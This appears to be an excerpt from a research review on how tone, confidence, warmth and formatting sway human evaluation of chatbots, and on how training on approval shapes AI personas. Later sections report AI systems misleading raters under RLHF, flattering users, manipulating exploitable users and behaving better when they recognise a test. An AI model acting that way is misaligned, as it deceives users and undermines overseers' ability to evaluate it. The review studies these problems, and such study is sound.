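This experiment changed the arguments as well as the tone. The rational versions used statistics while the emotional ones told personal stories, and the pessimistic versions dwelt on loss and never mentioned hope. People who rate a chatbot as more competent because it cites figures are not clearly biased, although Alex had instructions to make the figures up. In a separate test, people correctly identified whether Alex was authoritative or submissive only 59% of the time, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of authority. Participants were also not giving away their own money.

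### Do people want chatbots to sound human?

The effect of a human-like style may be weaker than it was a few years ago. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) reports a near-replication of a 2019 experiment by Liebrecht and Van der Weegen on "conversational human voice", a personal, informal style that companies use with customers. The style still increased social presence, which improved opinions of the brand, but the effects were generally smaller than in 2019. The style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed. Customers may now expect chatbots to sound human, or the original study may have overestimated the effects, as the first politeness experiments probably did.

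When asked directly, 76% of participants in the ten-country study said they would prefer a chatbot more human-like than the one they had just used. People's choices between actual responses don't match this stated preference.

Cheng and colleagues measured human-like tone by using GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how likely a text is to follow "he said" or "she said" rather than "it said". The score is the logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities, so "Hello!" scores above zero and a line of computer code scores below it. They then scored more than 400,000 examples, including five collections in which people had chosen between responses to the same prompt.

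In all five collections, the preferred responses sounded slightly less human on average. The largest gap was about 4%, in a collection with many questions about politics and values. Greetings seemed to be an exception, but the difference there was not significant.

People may have preferred the less human-like responses because they were better answers, not because of their tone. In one example, a user asked how to make a piece of code run asynchronously. The more human-like response only promised to help, while the preferred one explained how to do it. Cheng and colleagues found an extreme case in the mathematics questions of RewardBench, a standard benchmark, where the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct ones. Anyone who picked the correct answers would therefore seem to dislike the word.

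The researchers therefore trained a model to sound less human and asked people to compare its responses with the original model's on 500 prompts. People preferred the less human-like response for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This direct test shows no clear preference either way, so it does not support the paper's broader claim that users prefer less human-like text.

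People's comments help explain the near tie. Some liked the original model because it was "friendly" and "engaging". Others found the less human-like responses "less wordy" and "more to the point", or objected to an AI saying sorry when it cannot feel anything. The new model also left out pleasantries and gave more information in fewer words, so even this comparison did not isolate the effect of tone.

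### When a preference for warmth is a bias

The persona people want from a chatbot depends on what they are doing. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people used sliders to adjust eight aspects of a chatbot's personality while discussing a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a problem with a team at work. They chose different personalities for different conversations, although they generally wanted the chatbot to be engaging, helpful and decent. These were real preferences, because people knew what they were changing and could see the result.

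Feeling close to a chatbot or wanting to use it again is also partly a matter of taste, but it would be a bias if the persona changed whether people judged an answer correct. Testing for that bias requires keeping the substance of the answers fixed, and only the two experiments by Yazan and colleagues came close to doing so. The flood experiment had no correct answer, so it could not show whether warmth made people's judgments worse. The clearest sign of bias is therefore that people in the factual experiment agreed more with wrong answers when those answers were warm, but this is one modest result.

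Even so, a small bias of this kind could matter when evaluators compare two models of similar quality. If they only say which reply they prefer, a vote for the warmer one could mean they enjoyed its tone or they thought it was more accurate.

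## Do confident wording and polished format hide errors from evaluators?

A warm tone seems to make people accept more answers, both right and wrong, which looks like leniency. Confident wording and a polished format might also reduce sensitivity, meaning that evaluators notice fewer of an answer's faults. Evaluators who enjoy a fluent answer can still report a mistake if they notice it, but if they miss it, the developer can't tell their high score from one given for good work.

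To measure this, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they either plant them or compare ordinary evaluators with people who check more carefully.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up, marked each answer for several kinds of error. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers more carefully themselves.

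| Style of answer | Answers crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, crowdworkers reported fewer errors, while the researchers found more errors. The researchers' figures are rough, because 300 answers across five styles leaves about 60 for each, and their percentages probably come from only 6, 12 and 14 faulty answers. It is therefore uncertain whether the assertive answers contained more errors. But even equal error rates would not explain why crowdworkers reported errors three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones.

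The models wrote new answers for each style, so the substance changed along with the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers could also tell the tone of the answers they were checking. If it influenced them too, they would have missed some errors in the assertive answers, and the true gap would be wider than the table shows.

Complex language did not hide errors in the same way. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.4% of complex answers and 5.1% of simple ones, and the researchers also found fewer errors in the complex answers.

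### What "I'm not sure" changes

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) kept the content of each AI answer fixed and changed only its opening words. The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and all could search the internet. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine that was right half the time. For some, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", no hedges, or no AI answers.

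| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| First-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges helped people reject wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, works out to about 0.8 without hedges and 1.2 with first-person hedges. The separate analysis of right and wrong answers was exploratory.

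The improvement is surprising because the researchers attached the hedges at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. If people had had no way to check, the same hedges might only have made them more sceptical of everything.

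Small differences in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those introduced by "I would answer it's" and 96% of those introduced by "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences in reliance between phrases could easily be due to chance.

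### Flaws in a confident chain of reasoning

Many models now display their reasoning, which gives evaluators more to inspect but can also persuade them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in such reasoning. They took 400 social situations, each a picture with a short description, and had a model reason step by step to a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Each situation appeared once with the verdict that matched a published benchmark and once with the opposite one.

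The researchers first checked that the reasoning was sound, then left some chains clean and damaged the others in one of three ways:

- **Omission:** They removed a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- **Contradiction:** They reversed the main claim of one sentence so that it conflicted with another.
- **Hallucination:** They added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

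They also varied the tone by swapping a few words. Hedged versions used words like "might" and "possibly", neutral ones used "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones used "definitely" and "without doubt". Each of 800 people read one chain, said whether it contained an error, and rated out of 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system. The last column shows how often people missed the error and also gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust.

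| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust | Missed the error and relied on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 13.0% |

Omissions were by far the hardest errors to find. After adjusting for the 15.5% of people who reported an error in clean reasoning, d′ is about 0.7 for omissions and 1.5 for contradictions. Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but to notice an omission, they have to work out what the argument needed and see that it is missing. Some readers may also have filled the gap themselves and not counted it as an error because the missing step seemed too obvious to state.

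People missed twice as many omissions as contradictions. Among those who missed the error, a similar share relied on the system in both cases (45% for omissions and 47% for contradictions), so people both missed the error and relied heavily on the system about twice as often with omissions. People who missed either kind of flaw trusted the system about as much as they did when its reasoning was sound.

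Confident wording lowered the share of people who reported an error from 47.0% with a neutral tone to 40.5%, while hedged wording raised it to 50.4%. Agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny, but these percentages seem to include reasoning without errors, because their average of 46% is close to the 48% average for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58% for flawed reasoning alone. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms about sound reasoning, which would mean that people had become less willing to report errors, not less able to detect them. Tone had its largest effect on omissions, which suggests that people did miss some real errors, but settling the question would require separate false-alarm rates for each tone.

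People's opinion of the verdict had a clearer effect on their error reports. When the reasoning was clean, 4% reported an error if the verdict matched the benchmark, compared with 27% if it did not. People also caught more of the omissions when the verdict did not match (48% against 31%), but false alarms rose so much that their sensitivity to omissions (d′) fell from about 1.3 to 0.6. An evaluator who reports a flaw in an argument may therefore be objecting only to its conclusion.

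### Explanations, sources and visible contradictions

Explanations and links to sources can contain evidence, but they can also make an answer look well supported to someone who never examines them. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was right half the time. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

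| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only an answer, they agreed with wrong answers more than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both. Adding sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which helped people tell them apart.

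Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, compared with 28% if it had one.

The benefit of sources depended on the links being real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every chatbot's citations, and people had to open them to get the most from them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time and those who didn't 24%, compared with about 20% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link, and several said that the presence of sources alone made an answer more credible.

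Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. When the explanation contradicted itself, people still agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time, even though the text contained what they needed to reject it. The rate was 83% for the other wrong answers. This comparison involves only three questions, which may have differed from the others in difficulty.

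### Length, layout and the speed of text

The way text appears on a screen can change people's opinions of it even when the words are the same. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) had 297 people watch an AI tool add a passage to a story or a business document. The passage appeared at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute, or at 600 words a minute backwards or in random order.

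People rated the writing highest when it appeared at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than most people read. How the text was displayed explained only about 2% of the variation in these ratings. Text that appeared at 160 or 600 words a minute seemed more human-like than faster text, and people trusted the tool less when text appeared backwards or at random. Some attributed the differences to the writing itself. One person said slow text gave the "illusion" that the computer was using more power, which led them to assume the response was accurate.

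Zhou and colleagues did not plant any errors, so their results show that perceived quality changed, but not whether people would have missed more mistakes. Similarly, no published experiment on layout seems to have kept an answer's words fixed, varied only its headings, bullet points and bold type, and counted the errors people missed.

The evidence about length is better. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. A clearer display can also raise confidence more than it improves judgment. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking the work of an agent that operates a computer, which showed people the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People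 found errors faster with it and felt surer of their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

### Why fluency takes the place of checking

One explanation is that people treat fluency as a sign of competence. This is often sensible with humans, because someone who explains a subject clearly and without hesitation usually knows something about it. Fluency is a weaker sign in language models, which can write just as fluently when they are wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

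A first impression can also affect how people judge particular faults. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. The mismatch didn't make the answer's facts any less true, and the researchers had told crowdworkers to judge facts separately from the request, but they still reported more factual errors in these answers. If a bad impression leads people to see errors that aren't there, they could plausibly overlook real errors when their impression is good.

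The other explanation is that checking takes time, and people use an answer's polish as an excuse to skip it. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 to check two answers for seven kinds of error each, and the median pay came to over £13 an hour. That implies less than three minutes per pair, which leaves little time to look up facts. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described adjusting their checks to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. Some of these adjustments were deliberate and reasonable, but people also described lapses they had not noticed at the time. Sometimes they noticed only when a visible failure made them pay attention again.

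The two explanations predict different results when checking is easy. If a confident tone mainly discourages checking, its effect should disappear once people check, but if it changes how convincing a claim seems, some of the effect should remain, especially for claims that a quick search can't settle. People searched more in response to "I'm not sure", which supports the first explanation, but the experiments on reasoning chains used moral arguments that people could not look up.

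Wrong answers can mislead people even without confident wording. In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI (47.8% against 64.7%). *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analyses 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's suggestions made people much more accurate when the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. People who instead worked on parts of each question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show this imbalance.

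### Do experts find more?

In the closest comparison, by Hosking and colleagues, the researchers found several times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers did, but they were not specialists in gin recipes or consumer products. Their advantage may have come more from time and motivation than from knowledge, in which case better-paid crowdworkers could have matched them.

Subject experts can be hard to mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. The players first agreed on their own answer, then saw two AI answers with explanations and confidence scores. They switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time when their own was right, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer 3.9% of the time when their own was wrong.

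These figures are far better than those for the people who used Theta, but the comparison is unfair to Theta's users because the quiz players committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, discussed it with teammates and learned from the results of earlier questions. When their AI partners disagreed, the players got better at choosing the right one, from 27% to 75% over the tournament. The study had no group of ordinary players, so it can't show how much of this came from expertise.

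Even these experts responded to surface features. The best predictors of whether an AI answer was right were how well its explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent the reasoning was. The players' choices depended more on whether the explanation contained quotations and used wording similar to the question's. The exception was evidence from the question itself, which predicted both correct answers and players' choices.

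Experts also take shortcuts in their own fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes experienced programmers who treated a coding agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Passing tests is good evidence, but only about the faults the tests cover. Faults that nobody thought to test for are the hardest to notice, as are omissions in reasoning.

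### When confidence is useful evidence

Defenders of confident wording can reply that it is informative when a system is well calibrated, meaning its answers are right about as often as its wording implies. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 of them confident and 95% correct, and 50 of them hedged and 65% correct. An evaluator with time to check only half should check the hedged ones, and would find 17 or 18 of the 20 errors. If the wording were unrelated to accuracy, checking half would find about 10. A rule that made every answer sound equally cautious would remove this information.

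Results from Steyvers and colleagues support the reply. When the researchers adjusted a model's explanations to reflect its internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence came closer to the model's. By contrast, the confidence scores from the quiz players' AI partners were of little use when people most needed them. When players chose an answer because of its score, they were right only 52% of the time. Those systems used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

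The first step in testing a current model would be to collect its answers from ordinary use, group them by how confident they sound, and count how many in each group are correct. The sample would need to include answers with omissions and other subtle faults, because a model could be well calibrated on quiz questions but overconfident about whether a report is complete. Good average calibration would not be enough if the few confident errors were the most serious, since evaluators who trust the wording would leave them unchecked.

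The second step would be an experiment with three groups of evaluators. The first would see each answer in the model's own wording, the second would see the same answers with the expressions of confidence shuffled between them, and the third would see neutral wording throughout. If the first group found the most errors for the same number of false alarms, the model's expressions of confidence would be helping them. If the first two groups did equally well, any benefit would come from people checking more when they see hedges, as in the medical experiment. No such test seems to have been published for current models.

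## Can a system come to present itself in the way that pleases its evaluators?

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided how a system looked, sounded or worded its answers. Outside the laboratory, evaluators have some influence over presentation, because developers use their ratings to train systems and choose which versions to release. If people prefer a confident or friendly answer to an equally good plain one, later versions may sound more confident or friendly.

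A system can acquire a pleasing presentation through design, training or adaptation. Its designers can choose that presentation, as a company does when it decides that its assistant should be warm. Training on approval can favor such a presentation even if nobody intends it. A finished system can also adapt its manner to each person or test. All three can affect the same product. The evidence for design is much stronger than the evidence for adaptation.

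### Personas that designers choose

Companies say that they design personas. Anthropic's alignment team says on its web page, *Alignment*, that it works to "develop and implement the ideal persona" for the company's assistant, Claude. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI describes changes meant to improve ChatGPT's default personality. An ideal persona need not be the most pleasing one, since a company may want its assistant to be frank.

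Meta tuned a model to appeal to the people who would vote on it. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised the model's second place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. But Meta had earned this rank with an experimental version "optimized for conversationality", which it did not release. That version wrote long, chatty answers with many emojis. When the leaderboard's operators added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

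The drop doesn't measure the effect of tone alone, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. Meta also had many chances to find a version that voters liked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the company privately tested 27 variants before the Llama 4 release. If 27 equally good models differ only in their luck with voters, the best score will average about two standard deviations above the mean. A company that publishes only its best score can therefore appear to have made progress when it has not.

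### What a warm persona can do to accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether giving a model a warm persona changes more than its tone. They used five models, including a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and had each chatbot reply rewritten in a warmer style meant to keep the same content. They trained the models on the warmer replies and compared them with their original versions on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

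The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were.

| What the user's message contained | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

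In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), most models will explain that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response" and discuss how it could help.

Warmth seems to have caused most of the increase in errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, error rates rose by at most 3 percentage points and in some cases fell, by as much as 13. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, apart from one small model on one test, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the increase.

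The size of the effect is less clear. According to the abstract, error rates rose by 10 to 30 points, but the average increase was below 9 points on each of the four sets of questions. Rewriting the replies to be warmer may also have softened some facts, which would have taught the models to be vague as well as warm. A company could also train a model for warmth and accuracy together, which this experiment did not test.

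This training shows that a warm persona can reduce the quality of a model's answers. It does not show that evaluators make models warm, because it involved no ratings. The lower quality is a particular problem if evaluators are also more willing to accept wrong answers in a warm tone, as one of the earlier experiments on chatbot personas found.

### Picking the best of 16 answers

A model can also acquire a pleasing presentation without a designer choosing it. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to the same question, and a developer keeps the one that evaluators rate highest. Let the rating be

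rating = quality + b × presentation

where b is how much presentation counts compared with quality. Suppose too that quality and presentation vary independently from answer to answer, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The ratings then have a standard deviation of √(1 + b²). The highest of 16 values from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Quality and presentation both contribute to that lead, so on average quality rises by 1.77 / √(1 + b²) and presentation by b times that amount.

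| Weight on presentation (b) | Gain in quality | Gain in presentation | Gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |

With b = 0.5, the developer loses only about a tenth of the possible gain in quality, so selection by rating still works well. But the chosen answer is also more pleasing than average, although nobody intended this. As b rises, the gain in quality shrinks while the gain in rating grows. A developer who looked only at the ratings would think the third row showed the most improvement, although it has the smallest gain in quality.

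Evaluators can select one style of presentation over another only if the model's presentation varies across the 16 answers.

### When quality is hard to improve

RLHF makes highly rated answers more likely, so its effect is similar to picking the best-rated answer out of 16, even though it doesn't usually work that way. Training the model on the winning answers moves its average towards them. Its answers still vary around that higher average, so the next round of ratings can push it further in the same direction. If the spread stayed the same, five rounds with b = 0.5 would raise quality by 7.9 and presentation by 3.9.

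In practice, quality often stops improving before presentation does. A model may already answer most questions correctly, or it may lack the knowledge to do better, and in either case its 16 answers will be about equally good. Suppose the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.2 while presentation varies as much as before. With b still at 0.5, the best-rated answer now gains 0.13 in quality and 1.64 in presentation. Although the evaluators' standards have not changed, presentation now accounts for about 86% of the increase in rating, up from 20% at the start, because the answers differ so little in quality.

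Selection can even make answers worse if more pleasing presentation comes with lower quality, as it did in the warmth experiment. In the last example, a correlation of −0.5 between the two would make the winning answer slightly lower in quality than the average answer.

Several things can slow or stop the trend. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. People may also tire of a style, so that b falls to zero or becomes negative once every answer begins with praise. Kadambi and colleagues found that most of the benefit of warmth came from avoiding coldness, which suggests that evaluators' approval levels off as warmth increases. The example explains how approval can shape a persona, but experiments are needed to measure how much it does.

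### Trained to look right

In an early case, from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which looked better. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball instead learned to move between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The researchers added lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

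Some of the hand's movements happened to look like a grasp, people approved of them, and training made them more common. This did not require the system to have any concept of a camera or a viewer.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in language models. They used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, so their results are now dated. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. People judged each model's work from before and after reinforcement learning, without being told which version had produced it.

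The question-answering model was trained in two ways, one using a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other using a reward model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
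|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' work was hardly more correct after training. In the first row, people approved far more of the wrong answers, but overall approval rose by 6 points. Unless fewer than a quarter of the answers were wrong, people must have approved a smaller share of the right ones, which suggests that they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. They misjudged 58.5% of the answers after training, up from 42.9%, while random guessing would have misjudged 50%.

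Evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. The readers used the full three minutes with both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often. The problem therefore came mainly from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

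Much of the change was in the content of the answers rather than their tone. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests the students tried. Giving every answer the same neutral tone would therefore not remove the problem.

The programming result also has a weaker link to human approval than the title suggests. No large collection of human judgments existed for that task, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests instead of using human preferences. This reward still predicted people's verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts predicted another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

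### Answers that take the user's side

Agreeing with people is an easy way to please them. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, collected 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong. Eleven leading models supported the writer's actions in 51% of these cases on average.

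The researchers then tested how people respond to such support in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict of this kind and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

People rated the supportive replies as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right, by about 25% in the live conversations and more in the imagined ones, and less willing to apologise or put things right. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests this was partly because the supportive replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which gave users less reason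 to reconsider.

Some of the quality ratings may have been justified. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some people may have deserved support. In the imagined conflicts, though, researchers could use the forum's verdict as a standard, and people still preferred the reply that contradicted it.

One experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and another varied whether people thought it came from a human or an AI. Neither change significantly affected how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Agreement mattered more than warmth, so just making a flattering model sound more neutral would probably not prevent the harm.

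### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

These results suggest that training on users' ratings would make a model more agreeable, and this appears to have happened at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

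OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

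OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. The company gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests of behaviour looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions.

This is the best evidence that selection has shaped the persona of a widely used product, because it comes from the company that trained the model. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training a version without the thumbs-up reward to see whether the flattery disappeared. Design also played a part, since the company had set out to improve the model's personality.

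Users can also put pressure on a company after training. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they missed the older model's warmth, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update after a few days, so the protesters were not defending it. They were a self-selected group, so their protests don't show what most users preferred. Still, the protests, which were partly about the model's persona, persuaded the company to delay removing it, whether or not its replacement gave better answers.

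### Adapting to a particular evaluator

Design and selection change a system before anyone uses it, whereas adaptation would mean that the finished system behaves differently depending on who is judging it or whether it seems to be facing a test.

Models respond to the people they talk to. In the warmth experiment, even the original models made more errors when a user stated a false belief, and the warm models' extra errors were most common when users sounded sad. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. But a model can react to a sad message without treating its sender as an evaluator. Good teachers also change their manner to suit a student, which would be a bias only if they changed the facts too.

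Training can teach a model to treat some raters differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users rewarded harmful or manipulative answers, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can adapt to its raters, but another language model played the users, and the researchers had designed some of them to be easy to exploit.

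There is also evidence that models present themselves more favourably when they appear to recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Display Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys*, Salecha and colleagues (2024) gave models a standard personality questionnaire and varied how many questions they saw at once. When the models saw more questions, which made the questionnaire's purpose easier to recognise, they described themselves as more outgoing and less anxious. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.2 standard deviations of human scores, which is a large change. However, the models may have been copying how people answer such questionnaires, and their behaviour in conversation may not have changed.

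A more recent case concerns conduct rather than persona. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested before release, its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. One possible reason was that the model recognised the tests, so Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that recognition. Some of the misaligned behaviour then returned.

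That experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of tests with ordinary use, because the researchers changed the model's apparent awareness of the test while keeping the test the same. It suggests that a model's good behaviour can depend partly on signs that someone is checking. It doesn't show that the model becomes warmer or more confident to please a rater. To test that, researchers could ask a current model the same questions while changing only what it is told about who will grade the answers, then have people score the tone and accuracy of the answers without knowing what the model was told.

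### Why pleasing behaviour does not prove intent

None of these results shows that a system wants to please anyone. Training on approval makes approved behaviour more common whatever happens inside the model, as it did with the robot hand. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that had almost perfectly spotted bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on their own model's misleading work. This doesn't rule out an intention to mislead, but it is a reason not to assume that misleading output from ordinary training works the same way as deliberate sabotage.

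A model may be planning to please its evaluator even if its written reasoning doesn't mention one. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Even when a model does mention an evaluator, researchers still have to test whether that changed its answer, as they did with Sonnet 4.5.

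### How far a trained persona spreads

The argument about selection holds only if a style that people reward in one conversation also appears in others. Lindsey gives a reason to doubt this, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a company struggles to give its model a consistent character on purpose, people's approval is unlikely to produce one by accident. A model might learn to flatter people who ask for personal advice but remain blunt when it reviews their code.

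In other studies, the effects of training spread further. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models on everyday conversations, and the extra errors appeared in medical and general knowledge questions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten problems, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations and on larger models. These methods targeted well-defined faults that existing tests could measure, and such faults may be easier to change than a whole character.

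If training on approval changes a model's behavior only in the kinds of situations people rate, that would limit the harm, but it could make the model harder to evaluate. Suppose people rate only short conversations, and training makes the model modest and careful only in those. Evaluators would see a modest, careful system, while someone who left it to work on a long task might get one that hides its mistakes. The model could appear to be adapting to its evaluators even if it couldn't tell when anyone was rating it.

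## What makes evaluations less sensitive to presentation?

If people's approval shapes how a system presents itself, a developer can weaken that influence by making presentation count for less in the ratings. In the example of the 16 answers, this means lowering b, the weight on presentation. Most methods either hide part of the presentation from evaluators or estimate its effect and subtract it afterwards, but none removes every effect of presentation.

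### Hiding the name

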